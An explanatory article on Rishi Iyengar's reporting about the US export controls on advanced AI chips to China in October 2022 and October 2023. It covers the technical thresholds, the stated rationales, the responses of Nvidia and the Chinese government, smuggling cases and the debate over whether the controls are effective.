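# Rishi Iyengar's reporting on the October 2022 and October 2023 US chip export controls

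## What did the October 2022 rules do, and what reasons did officials give?

Rishi Iyengar covers geopolitics and technology for *Foreign Policy*, a US magazine on international affairs. In October 2022 and October 2023, he reported on US export controls that restrict China's access to advanced computer chips and to the machines, parts and software needed to make them. Export controls forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS announced a rule on 7 October 2022 that was intended to cut Chinese buyers off from the processors used to train large AI models and to keep Chinese factories from making substitutes.

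Iyengar came to *Foreign Policy* from CNN Business, where over six years he edited India coverage from New Delhi and wrote about technology from San Francisco, according to Concordia's short biography, *Rishi Iyengar*. He also reported for *Time* from Hong Kong for two years. He studied political science at Fergusson College in Pune and journalism at Columbia University.

### Why China depended on US chips and tools

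Training an AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, over and over, until the model's outputs improve. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers, and most of it can run in parallel. A general-purpose processor works through relatively few calculations at a time. An AI chip, such as the A100 or H100 from the US company Nvidia, performs thousands at once. (These chips descend from graphics processing units, or GPUs, which engineers first built for video games, and many writers still call them GPUs.)

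One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so developers divide the work among thousands. The chips must repeatedly combine their partial results during training, and a chip does no useful work while it waits for data. Interconnect speed, or how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, can therefore limit training even when the chips calculate quickly. A developer with older chips can try to compensate by using more of them, but that takes more electricity and adds traffic between chips.

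In 2022 China had few alternatives to US suppliers. US companies designed more than 95 percent of the AI chips used there, according to an article in Time. Nvidia has no chip factories of its own and orders its chips from manufacturers abroad, chiefly in Taiwan, but those manufacturers also depend on US suppliers. Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf wrote in Lawfare in December 2022 that every chip factory in the world uses at least some US-made equipment. Chinese companies therefore relied on US technology whether they bought Nvidia's chips or designed their own and paid another company to make them.

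### The rule of 7 October 2022

Part of the policy had become public five weeks before the October announcement, which revealed the rest. On 1 September 2022, news emerged that Washington had barred Nvidia and its US rival AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. According to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, this partial disclosure caused confusion and weeks of criticism.

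The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) as an interim final rule, putting it into force while still inviting comments. Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls*, an outline for researchers at the US national laboratory, divides the rule into new entries on the list of controlled goods, wider powers over goods made abroad, controls that depend on who will use the goods or how, and restrictions on what US persons may do. The restrictions on US persons took effect on 12 October and the controls on AI chips on 21 October.

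The new control covered a chip only if it passed two thresholds, one of which was for computing power. BIS measured computing power by multiplying the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers processed. The rules now call this measure total processing performance. Chips process short, less precise numbers faster than long ones, so counting operations alone would overstate the computing power of a chip working on short numbers. A chip that performs 100 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,600, and it gets the same score if it performs 200 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

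The other threshold was for interconnect speed. A chip that met both thresholds was powerful alone and could also work alongside thousands of others, as supercomputers and large AI models require. The control did not cover graphics cards for games, which calculate quickly but have slow links. It also did not cover AI chips whose makers had deliberately slowed the links, a gap that Nvidia soon used. BIS also controlled computers containing the listed chips and required licences for items going into Chinese supercomputers.

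Next came the factories. BIS added certain chipmaking tools to the control list, and it required a licence for items bound for a factory in China that makes chips beyond these limits:

- for logic chips, which do the calculating, non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below;
- for DRAM, the working memory a computer uses while it runs, a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less;
- for NAND flash, the storage that keeps data when the power is off, 128 layers or more.

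A non-planar transistor stands up from the surface of the silicon, so the gate that switches it on and off can control it from several sides and less current leaks away. The nanometre figure for logic chips names a manufacturing generation and no longer measures any one part. Half-pitch is a real distance, half the spacing between neighbouring repeated features. Manufacturers of flash memory gain capacity by stacking layers. All three limits apply to what the factory makes, so a fairly ordinary machine could need a licence if it was going to an advanced production line, even if a plant making older chips could still buy it.

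BIS announced a "presumption of denial" for Chinese-owned factories, meaning it would refuse a licence unless the applicant could overcome that presumption. It would judge applications for factories in China owned by multinational companies case by case. A temporary general licence let companies continue some manufacturing work in China on goods for use elsewhere, to reduce disruption to supply chains. BIS also required licences for items that would help China develop or produce its own chipmaking tools.

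Because machines need people to install and maintain them, the rule also required US persons to obtain a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at certain factories in China. The term covers US citizens and permanent residents, wherever they live, as well as US companies. An American engineer at a Chinese chipmaker could therefore need a licence even without shipping anything.

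BIS extended its reach abroad through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to goods made in other countries with US technology, software or tools. It widened the rule for advanced computing chips, items going into Chinese supercomputers, and 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. Rasser and Wolf wrote in Lawfare that BIS needed this power because manufacturers made the AI chips outside the United States, and no other government controlled their export because the chips had so many commercial uses. They added that every factory had some US equipment, so every such chip in the world came under US jurisdiction.

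On paper, BIS left little room for working around any single control. A Chinese company that wants to train a large model cannot buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence. If it designs an equivalent and sends the design to a manufacturer in Taiwan, the foreign direct product rule covers the finished chip because it was made with US tools. A factory in China might take the order, but it now has trouble getting US tools, spare parts and engineers for its advanced lines. A Chinese toolmaker that hopes to fill that gap faces controls on parts for tools.

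The October 2022 rules largely left out older chips. China could still make the kinds used in cars, household electronics and telecommunications equipment. Many weapon systems also run on these chips, which fits poorly with one of the reasons officials gave for the rules.

### The reasons officials gave

BIS justified the rule mainly on military grounds. The stated purpose was to restrict China's ability to buy or make "certain high-end chips used in military applications". BIS argued that advanced chips help China's armed forces to produce advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to plan and decide faster and more accurately, and to develop autonomous systems. It was particularly concerned about supercomputers, and described China as "rapidly developing exascale supercomputing capabilities" (quoted in the law firm Thompson Hine's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to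 Implement Additional Export Controls*, 2022). Weapons designers can use exascale machines, which perform a billion billion calculations per second, to simulate what they cannot easily test.

Thea Rozman Kendler, then the assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, also cited surveillance as a reason. She said China was using its supercomputing and AI capabilities to "monitor, track, and surveil its citizens" as well as to modernise its military.

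What US officials call civil-military fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology available to its armed forces, helps explain why BIS covered every buyer in China, including internet companies with no evident military business. In *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, an interview with the China analyst Jordan Schneider four days after the announcement, Wolf, a former BIS official, said BIS was responding to China's mobilisation of "vast resources" behind defence modernisation and fusion through advanced computing and chipmaking. On that view, a list of military buyers is of limited use because permitted buyers can pass chips to forbidden ones, so it makes more sense to restrict the whole country. The argument for a country-wide control depends heavily on how many chips were actually passed on this way.

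Wolf also connected the rule with a speech Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given three weeks earlier. Wolf said basically everything in the speech was now regulated in some form. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) had named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the technologies that would matter most in the coming decade. He compared this with the Pareto principle, suggesting that a fifth of the technologies might decide four fifths of the country's success. The administration called the corresponding trade policy "small yard, high fence", meaning that the government would strictly guard a few critical technologies and leave other trade open.

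Sullivan said the United States had until then followed a "sliding scale" on export controls, trying to stay "only a couple of generations ahead". He said this was no longer enough, and that the country had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

Suppose, for illustration, that the best chips double in performance every two years and that the 2022 export limit matched the best chip of that year. Under a sliding scale, the US government raises the limit as technology advances, and China stays about the same number of generations behind. If the limit stays fixed, the gap grows without any further US decision. The best chip China may buy has half the performance of the best available after two years, and an eighth after six.

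A policy of seeking "as large of a lead as possible" also needs a different justification from the military one, because it has no clear stopping point. If officials are worried about a particular weapon, they can ask how much computing it takes to design that weapon and set the limit there. Outside observers saw the wider aim at once. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, that the rules aimed to "fatally undermine" China's capacity to make chips. The law scholars Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) later wrote that US officials wanted to choke off chips that powered China's military modernisation and intelligence surveillance "as well as its broader economy". BIS and Sullivan could both have meant what they said, since a lead in computing is partly a military lead, but the BIS statements alone suggest a narrower policy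 than the one Sullivan described.

Sullivan cited Russia as a precedent. Earlier in 2022 the United States and its allies had imposed severe technology restrictions on Russia, and he said these had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He argued that export controls could therefore go beyond prevention to "impose costs on adversaries" and, over time, weaken their forces on the battlefield. Sullivan did not mention China in this passage, but Wolf and others readily read it as a guide to the October rule.

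The comparison with the Russian measures is weaker than it looks. Dishwasher chips are old and simple, the sort that BIS mostly left China free to make, so the October rule cannot have been meant to work by depriving China's weapons factories of ordinary electronics. Its military effect would have to come indirectly, through research, simulation and AI systems that China could not build or could build only later. That effect may be serious, but Russia's dishwasher chips are not evidence for it. Sullivan also credited the Russian measures to the United States together with "our allies and partners", whereas BIS acted on AI chips when no other country controlled them.

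### Iyengar's coverage in October 2022

*Foreign Policy* published Iyengar's article "Biden Short-Circuits China" on 28 October 2022, three weeks after the announcement, while Washington was still discussing how far the policy would go. The day before, Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce who ran BIS, had answered questions about the policy at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that published the transcript as *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022). JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China* quotes Estevez as saying that BIS would keep looking at "other areas" besides semiconductors.

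Schneider, the analyst who had interviewed Wolf and was then at the Rhodium Group, a research firm, told Iyengar that rebuilding the supply chain without US technology would take "hundreds of billions of dollars and an incredible amount of engineering talent". At the cutting edge, the work is so specialised that for any one step "there's only a handful of firms in the world that can do it", and a country locked out of one step cannot make the chips.

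Schneider explains well why the parts of the rule reinforce one another. To make the advanced chips he had in mind, China would need to replace every missing step. His argument doesn't apply to older chips, which Chinese factories went on producing. He told Iyengar what replacing those steps would take but did not call it impossible, and a government that regards chips as a matter of national survival may decide to do it.

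Schneider's remarks to Iyengar concern what China could do about the controls. He said more about what Washington wanted from them in *A Bombshell For U.S.-China Tech Relations*, an essay published in Noema the same month. He called the chip rules the "most dramatic manifestation" so far of Sullivan's vision and expected that Republicans in power would almost certainly add to the restrictions.

When BIS revised the rule a year later, Iyengar (2023), in *Biden Turns a Few More Screws on China's Chip Industry*, quoted Emily Kilcrease, who directed the energy, economics and security programme at CNAS. She called the 2022 rules "kind of a fundamental shift in policy" and thought the administration had since backed away from it a little, "at least in terms of rhetoric".

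## What changed in October 2023, and how did Nvidia and others respond?

On 17 October 2023, BIS rewrote the chip control it had issued a year earlier and released two other rules with it, more than 400 pages in all. *Foreign Policy* published Iyengar's article on the rules, "Biden Turns a Few More Screws on China's Chip Industry", two days later. In the article, Emily Kilcrease called the 2022 rules a fundamental shift but said of the new ones, "I don't think that they shift the landscape as significantly." Iyengar wrote that the US chip companies likely to be most affected "don't appear to be pressing the panic button, at least publicly".

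### The gap Nvidia had used

The 2022 controls set two thresholds, a total processing performance of 4,800 and an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 reached both, so Nvidia made a version for China, the A800, with the same computing power but links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second. It similarly modified the newer H100 to make the H800. Both versions were legal. Intel also adapted a chip, the Gaudi 2, and began selling it in China in July 2023.

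The slower links hindered Chinese buyers less than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had hoped. Developers can hide some of the delay by letting chips calculate while data is still on its way, and Worldcrunch noted that for some work the difference in bandwidth hardly affected the results. BIS wrote in the new rule that it had learned of chips outside the 2022 control with "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

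### The new tests for chips

BIS dropped the interconnect limit and now looks at a chip's total processing performance, its performance density, and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centers.

The 2023 rule still defines total processing performance as trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length, but it specifies how to calculate it. Each step in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third counts as two operations, as it does on chipmakers' data sheets. Exporters add up the performance of all the processing units on the chip, and if the chip can work at several bit lengths, they use the highest result.

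The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

312 × 16 = 4,992

That is over 4,800. Performance density is this score divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimetres. The A100 has 826 of them:

4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.04

The A800 has the same computing power on the same area, so it gets the same two scores. It passed the 2022 rules because its links were slow. The 2023 rules dropped link speed as a criterion, so its score of 4,992 was enough to require a licence.

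BIS worried that Chinese companies would buy larger numbers of weaker chips and combine them, so it used density to decide which of those chips to restrict. Lowering the computing-power limit to 1,600 on its own would also have caught old data-center chips and ordinary gaming cards, according to CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Density helps to separate new, efficient chips from old ones because better designs and factories get more computing out of each square millimetre. BIS set the stricter density limit at 5.92, just below the A100's figure, as Rhodium Group's *All In* pointed out.

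If a company split the A100's design into three chips, each with a third of the computing power and a third of the area, each chip would score 1,664, far below 4,800. But its density would still be 6.04, so it would need a licence. Putting several small chips on one circuit board doesn't avoid the requirement either, because BIS counts the board's combined performance.

For a sale to China, the tests work out like this:

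| Type of chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | What the exporter needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| Data center | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| Data center | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| Data center | 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
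| Data center | Anything lower on these measures | | Nothing under this control |
| Other | 4,800 or more | Any | Advance notice to BIS |
| Other | Under 4,800 | Any | Nothing under this control |

An exporter who gives notice must wait up to 25 days while BIS and other agencies decide whether the sale needs a licence. The notice requirement covers Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, because of its high computing power. CSET noted that nobody outside the government knew what standard officials would apply. The notices also give BIS an early view of what companies are selling just below the limit.

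### Buyers outside China

The 2022 chip control applied to China and Macau. In October 2023, BIS extended it to another 43 countries by CSET's count, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia. BIS said it wanted to stop chips reaching China through third countries, especially those with commercial and research ties to China in AI.

BIS normally refuses licences for exports to countries under a US arms embargo, such as Iran and Russia. It normally approves them for the other countries on the list, including Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China or another embargoed country. In CSET's example, Alibaba and OVHcloud each want Nvidia's H100 for a subsidiary in Saudi Arabia. BIS would probably refuse Alibaba, which is Chinese, and approve OVHcloud, which is French.

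The headquarters test also applies in friendly countries. A Tencent subsidiary in Germany would need a licence for the same chip, and BIS would decide case by case. According to CSET, BIS had never before used a headquarters test to prevent evasion. BIS was responding to reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers abroad.

A Chinese company could still pay a US cloud provider for time on chips that it could not buy, and BIS only asked for comments on what to do about this. That is a sizeable omission if the aim is to limit the training of AI models, because a company can train a model on rented chips almost as well as on chips it owns.

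### Chipmaking tools and Chinese chip designers

The second rule added more types of chipmaking tools to the control list and extended licence requirements for tools to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes. It also narrowed and clarified the restrictions on US persons, which had led foreign companies with factories in China to rush to apply for licences in 2022.

Its most contentious part concerned lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML dominates this market. China could not buy its most advanced machines, but manufacturers can make fine circuits on older ones by splitting a pattern into parts and printing them one after another. The machine must line up the silicon very precisely each time. The Dutch government required licences for these older machines if their alignment error was 1.5 nanometres or less. BIS extended the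 US control to errors of up to 2.4 nanometres, which Rhodium said would cover a machine two generations older than the one at the Dutch limit.

BIS also claimed authority over certain foreign-made lithography machines even if they contained no US parts, but exempted countries with equivalent controls. The Netherlands had already joined the US effort reluctantly, and Rhodium expected more friction.

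Repeated printing works better for phone chips than for AI chips. Rhodium illustrates this with Apple's A13 phone processor, which has about an eighth of the A100's area. About 600 A13s fit on one silicon wafer, so 20 random defects would leave 580 good chips, or 97 percent. Only 66 A100s fit on the same wafer, so 20 defects would leave 46, or 70 percent. This rough calculation assumes that each defect ruins a different chip, but it explains why a Chinese factory that can supply a phone maker may still struggle to make AI processors at a reasonable cost.

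In the third rule, BIS added two Chinese AI chip designers, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries to the Entity List, 13 entities in all. Under the foreign direct product rule, manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan now need a US licence to send these companies the chips they design. BIS also told manufacturers to investigate whether a chip for any other customer is controlled if its design has more than 50 billion transistors and uses high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory fitted to AI chips.

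### Was Kilcrease right that less had changed?

Rhodium's analysts came close to the opposite view, writing that the package "exceeds the ambition" of the original controls. They have a good case if the measure is how many products, countries and companies the rules covered. For example, a French cloud company in Saudi Arabia had little reason to think about the 2022 chip rule, but a year later it needed a licence.

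Kilcrease was talking about policy, though, and her judgment of it holds up well. BIS kept the country-wide control it had introduced in 2022 and mostly worked on closing loopholes in it.

Kilcrease was also right that the language had softened, and her qualification, "at least in terms of rhetoric", was sensible because the new controls covered more chips. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the package, commerce secretary Gina Raimondo said the controls "maintain our clear focus on military applications" and promised to minimise "any unintended impact on trade flows". Her statement had none of Jake Sullivan's talk of "as large of a lead as possible". But CSET found that the new tests caught powerful gaming chips and weaker data-center chips, beyond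 those that developers needed for the most advanced AI models.

### How companies and the Chinese government responded

On the day of the announcement, Nvidia (2023) listed the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090 among the affected products in a filing with the US securities regulator. It warned that the rule could delay product development, make it harder to support existing customers and force it to move some operations out of the countries concerned. But it did not expect a "near-term meaningful impact" on its results because worldwide demand was so strong.

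Six days later, the government told Nvidia that the rule applied to it immediately instead of after 30 days. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, repeated that the company expected no meaningful impact in the near term, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*. Neither Nvidia nor the Commerce Department explained the change. However, BIS had argued in the rule that a long delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile, and the same worry would apply to a month in which they could still order A800s.

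Large orders were at stake. Fortune (2023) described a report that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and other Chinese technology companies had ordered more than $5 billion of Nvidia's chips for 2024. A spokesperson told the magazine that Nvidia was allocating its advanced chips to a "wide range of customers" in the United States and elsewhere. If Nvidia could sell every chip it could get made, a cancelled Chinese order mainly meant that another customer got its chips sooner.

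Other US companies said less. Reuters (2023) reported that Intel was "reviewing the regulations and assessing the potential impact" and that AMD did not immediately respond. They had some reason to wait before complaining. BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia, Intel and AMD benefit from US move on AI chips* (2023) reported that, deep in the rules, BIS invited the industry to suggest ways to keep selling AI chips to China for small and medium-sized systems.

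The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, was more critical. It warned that overly broad unilateral controls could harm the US industry without helping national security, because foreign customers would look for other suppliers. Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Commerce Strengthens Oct 7 Semiconductor Rules* reported this warning and Chinese representatives' accusation that the United States was breaking global trade rules and threatening the stability of the chip industry worldwide.

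The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already heard the industry's argument from a member of Congress, who, in commenting on the 2022 rule, passed on a constituent's prediction that foreign companies, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by US suppliers. BIS replied that it shared concerns about controls "that create an unlevel playing field" for US companies, but it kept the controls and tried to define them more precisely.

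China had already done more than protest, but its measures had not persuaded the US to hold back. Over the previous year, Rhodium noted, China had banned some products made by the US memory maker Micron and restricted exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in chipmaking. Restrictions on graphite, which battery makers need, followed in the same month as the US update.

### Was there really no panic?

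Investors were less calm than the companies. Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 7.8 percent on 17 October, their biggest intraday drop since December 2022, according to The Columbian's *U.S. restricts Nvidia made-for-China chips in new export rules*. SiliconANGLE's *US places new restrictions on AI chip exports to China* (2023) reported that by early afternoon Nvidia was down more than 4 percent, and Intel and AMD about 1 percent. However, Nvidia's share price had more than tripled since January.

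Iyengar's phrase "at least publicly" limited his claim to what the companies showed in public and allowed for private alarm, so the fall in share prices does not contradict him. Nvidia's reassurance deserves more weight than an ordinary press comment because a company can be liable for misleading investors in a securities filing, but it covered only the near term. Analysts at Morningstar looked further ahead and, in *Nvidia is Shrugging Off Chip Restrictions. Should it?*, expected "modest long-term headwinds" at worst.

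Nvidia's next results bore out its forecast, even though it lost most of its data-center sales in China. In November 2023 the company told investors that China and the other affected destinations had accounted for about 20 to 25 percent of its data-center revenue. It expected sales there to fall significantly that quarter and growth elsewhere to more than make up for it. In February 2024 it reported that China's share had dropped to a mid-single-digit percentage, while total data-center revenue had risen from $14.5 billion to $18.4 billion in one quarter. Nvidia's products were in short supply at the time, which probably made the loss less painful.

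### Raimondo's warning

Reuters' *Biden cuts China off from more Nvidia chips, expands curbs to more* (2023) said officials would probably update the new limits "at least annually". Rhodium thought the message to chip designers was "don't even bother" developing a high-performance chip for China, since the rules would eventually restrict it too.

The new limits still allowed some data-center chips to be sold in China. A chip of the A100's size could score just under 2,400, about half the A100's computing power. Its density would be about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which the notice requirement begins, so its maker could sell it in China without telling BIS. BIS also no longer limited the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit within these limits, and news of it emerged in November 2023.

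Raimondo addressed the practice in early December at the Reagan National Defense Forum, an annual meeting of defence officials and executives in California. If a company redesigned a chip around a particular limit and the new chip still let China do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day."

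## Can export controls limit China's AI capability?

Not all the officials behind the controls expected them to stop China. Raimondo later called trying to hold China back "a fool's errand" and the controls "speed bumps", according to the magazine article *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*. Supporters therefore need to show only that the controls slow China's AI for long enough to justify their drawbacks.

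### The case for denying chips

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Companies need very large numbers of advanced chips to train the most capable AI models and to run them for millions of users.
2. A few firms in the United States and allied countries design the best chips, manufacture them and build the chipmaking tools.
3. Their governments can therefore deny China both the chips and the means of making them.
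4. China cannot make up the loss soon, whether by building its own, buying elsewhere, smuggling or managing with less.

If all this is true, Chinese developers have less computing power than they would otherwise have had, and their AI advances more slowly.

Iyengar's October 2022 article contains part of this argument. Iyengar quoted Schneider as saying that only a handful of firms in the world can do any one step of cutting-edge chipmaking, which supports the claim that China would struggle to replace its suppliers. Schneider's remarks do not address how many chips AI needs, which was later disputed.

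In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model at the level of OpenAI's GPT-4 for $5.6 million. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary first published in The Wire China, attributed this to a gap in the early rules, though many people took it as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek had used the H800, a chip Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. The Commerce Department had noticed its mistake within a month of issuing the 2022 rules but took almost a year to correct it. If it had acted sooner, DeepSeek might have had to use the H20, which has less than a sixth of the H100's computing power.

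That is a fair defence of the idea behind the controls, though not of how the government carried them out. DeepSeek showed that good engineering can partly replace chips, but US companies can use the same efficient training methods on many more chips, so efficiency alone does not remove their advantage. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, when BIS wrote the 2022 rule, it underestimated how far developers could get by using large numbers of weaker chips, which was inefficient but worked.

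Jon Bateman, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, objected on different grounds in "Biden Is Now All-In on Taking Out China," an opinion essay published in *Foreign Policy* on 12 October 2022, about two weeks before Iyengar's article. He expected the controls to hurt China, but argued that most of the damage would be economic, out of all proportion to the military concerns officials cited, and that Washington had consulted its partners too little. On those grounds, the controls could be bad policy even if they slow China's AI.

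### Do the controls help China's chip industry?

Before the controls, Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy Chinese AI chips, because Nvidia's were better and the companies' engineers already knew how to program them. The controls gave Chinese chip designers customers who had no alternative. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* calls Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, the main beneficiary. With growing demand at home and no foreign competition, Huawei spent more on research, expanded production and improved its chips. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) likewise warned that cutting off US chips would push China to develop its own and so weaken US leadership.

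By September 2023, Huawei was selling a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. That chip is much more advanced than the 14- and 16-nanometre chips at which the 2022 controls on factories begin. CSIS considers the phone the most striking sign that Washington had underestimated China's ability to get around technical limits.

Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted its own chip industry anyway. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* recounts that the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from US technology in 2019. Chinese firms therefore had good reason to distrust US suppliers well before October 2022. On this view, selling Nvidia's chips to China would give its AI companies more computing power now without persuading Beijing to give up on Huawei.

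Huawei's output also makes Chinese factories look more capable than they are. Reports in October 2024 revealed that TSMC, in Taiwan, had made at least hundreds of thousands of AI chip dies for Huawei in violation of the controls, according to The Wire China. A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule requiring manufacturers to check their customers more carefully.

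Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. He was responding to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had said China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Both men have a stake in the dispute, since McGuire served in the administration that imposed the controls and Huang wants to sell chips.

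How far behind China stays depends partly on US policy. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published on 2 December, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds compare all the AI computing capacity installed in the United States with everything available to Chinese firms, and project the ratio under two policies. Under what they call a transactional policy, Washington lets Chinese firms rent US chips through the big American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, it restricts renting, stops smuggling and withdraws licences for Nvidia's H200. These are their figures for 2030:

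| US policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | US has 5 times as much | US has 3 times as much |
| Strict enforcement | US has 17 times as much | US has 5 times as much |

If Chinese production grows at the same rate regardless of US policy, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in both columns. But if the critics are right that strict enforcement would make Chinese production take off, the choice is between a transactional policy with slow Chinese growth and strict enforcement with fast growth, and the US lead is fivefold either way. On these projections, China's push for self-reliance could cancel the benefit of strict controls by 2030, but it would not make them counterproductive by then. The outlook for the United States might be worse after 2030, because China would have a much stronger chip industry.

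How much those later years matter depends on how AI develops. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over "recursive self-improvement", the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many advocates of strict controls think it could soon give the leader a decisive advantage. If so, a large lead in 2027 is worth considerable trouble later. Rhodium projects that strict enforcement would double the gap that year, from 6 times to 12 times. Huang and others regard recursive self-improvement as one more step in ordinary progress. If they are right, keeping China dependent on US chips may be worth more than a few years' lead.

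### Will allies hold the line?

Foreign suppliers may step in where US companies have to withdraw. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) compare the controls on China with those of CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. CoCom's controls leaked, and allies defected from them. Lind and Mastanduno expect restricting exports to China to be harder.

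The foreign direct product rule applies US law to foreign goods, which annoys the governments whose help Washington needs. In the National Bureau of Asian Research's *U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls on the PRC*, an expert said that no country was optimistic about the rule, because nobody wants another government to regulate its exports. Japan had essentially complied. South Korea was the greater worry, partly because its carmakers were already angry at their exclusion from US electric-vehicle subsidies. Washington gave Samsung and SK Hynix one-year exemptions for their factories in China.

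The Netherlands and Japan both adopted controls on chipmaking tools in early 2023, a better outcome than sceptics had feared, though neither named China as the target. Kilcrease (2025), whom Iyengar had quoted on the 2023 rules, discussed their agreement with the United States in *Choking on Export Controls?*, a July 2025 interview with the website War on the Rocks. She called the agreement a political success and a significant milestone, since the three countries had imposed joint controls in peacetime and outside the usual international bodies. She credited persistent diplomacy, detailed technical talks and the goodwill the Biden administration had built with allies, including through joint work on sanctions against Russia.

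But she also called it "a single tactical victory" within a larger contest. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands adopted all the US controls. For example, neither barred its citizens from working in advanced Chinese chip factories, which the United States had done in 2022. Kilcrease's explanation also suggests that if the coalition rests partly on goodwill, trade disputes with the same allies could weaken it, even disputes unrelated to chips.

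China still gets foreign chipmaking tools more than four years after the first rules. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress in December 2026, would ban exports to China of all ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion lithography machines, the older type that can print fine circuits in several passes. Congress would not need to debate this ban if US allies had already stopped these exports. For AI chips, however, Chinese buyers have turned mainly to Huawei, and no company in Europe, Japan or South Korea has replaced Nvidia.

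### Smuggling and rented chips

AI chips are small and valuable, and buyers far from Nvidia can resell them. CSIS notes that the New York Times reported in 2024 on a Shenzhen market where vendors described sales of hundreds or thousands of restricted chips. In December 2025, federal prosecutors in Houston announced that they had disrupted an operation to smuggle H100s and H200s to China. The same morning, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales there, according to the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership*.

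The most important known case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) sets out the timeline, partly from New York Times reporting. Three weeks after BIS introduced its headquarters test in October 2023, a newly created Singapore entity took over Megaspeed, and four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers or experience running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, received billions of dollars in financing and bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence because the buyer was nominally Singaporean.

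McGuire's account suggests that the headquarters test is weak because BIS had to rely on a company's place of registration and apparent ownership, which people can change in a few weeks. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. McGuire suspects that one of them was Aivres, the US affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur is on the Entity List, but US rules do not stop anyone from selling AI chips to a Chinese firm inside the United States.

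Huang answered questions about this before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He said he had probably become aware of possible smuggling around 2025. In his written testimony (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*), he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China, and said he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. He described new compliance posts at Nvidia and a technology called Fleet Intelligence for detecting smuggling, but conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

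McGuire writes that the senators repeatedly pressed Huang on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and that he was evasive. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether smuggled chips provide a small or large share of China's computing power. The controls are also harder to judge from China's AI progress, because Chinese developers may have had many more US chips than the rules allowed.

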